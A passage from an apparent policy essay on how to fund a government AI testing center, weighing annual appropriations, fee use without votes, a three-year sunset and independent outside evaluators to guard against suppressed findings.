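Legislators also have to decide how closely to control the money. The FDA can spend only as much of its drug fees as Congress allows in annual spending laws. This lets elected representatives question the agency every year, but it also lets them withhold money that companies have paid for reviews. The June draft would avoid that risk by letting the testing center use its fees without an annual vote. But the draft's whole section on the center would expire after three years, so developers could begin lobbying over renewal almost as soon as the center had hired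 its staff.

Neither a levy nor a pooled fund can protect evaluators from a government that does not want a problem reported. Even if developers pay all of a public agency's costs, the officials who control it can move its staff or stop it from publishing, as happened at the federal testing center in 2026. This is a good reason to spend some of the levy money on outside evaluators, who could repeat a few of the agency's unclassified tests each year and publish the results without needing permission from the agency or the developer.
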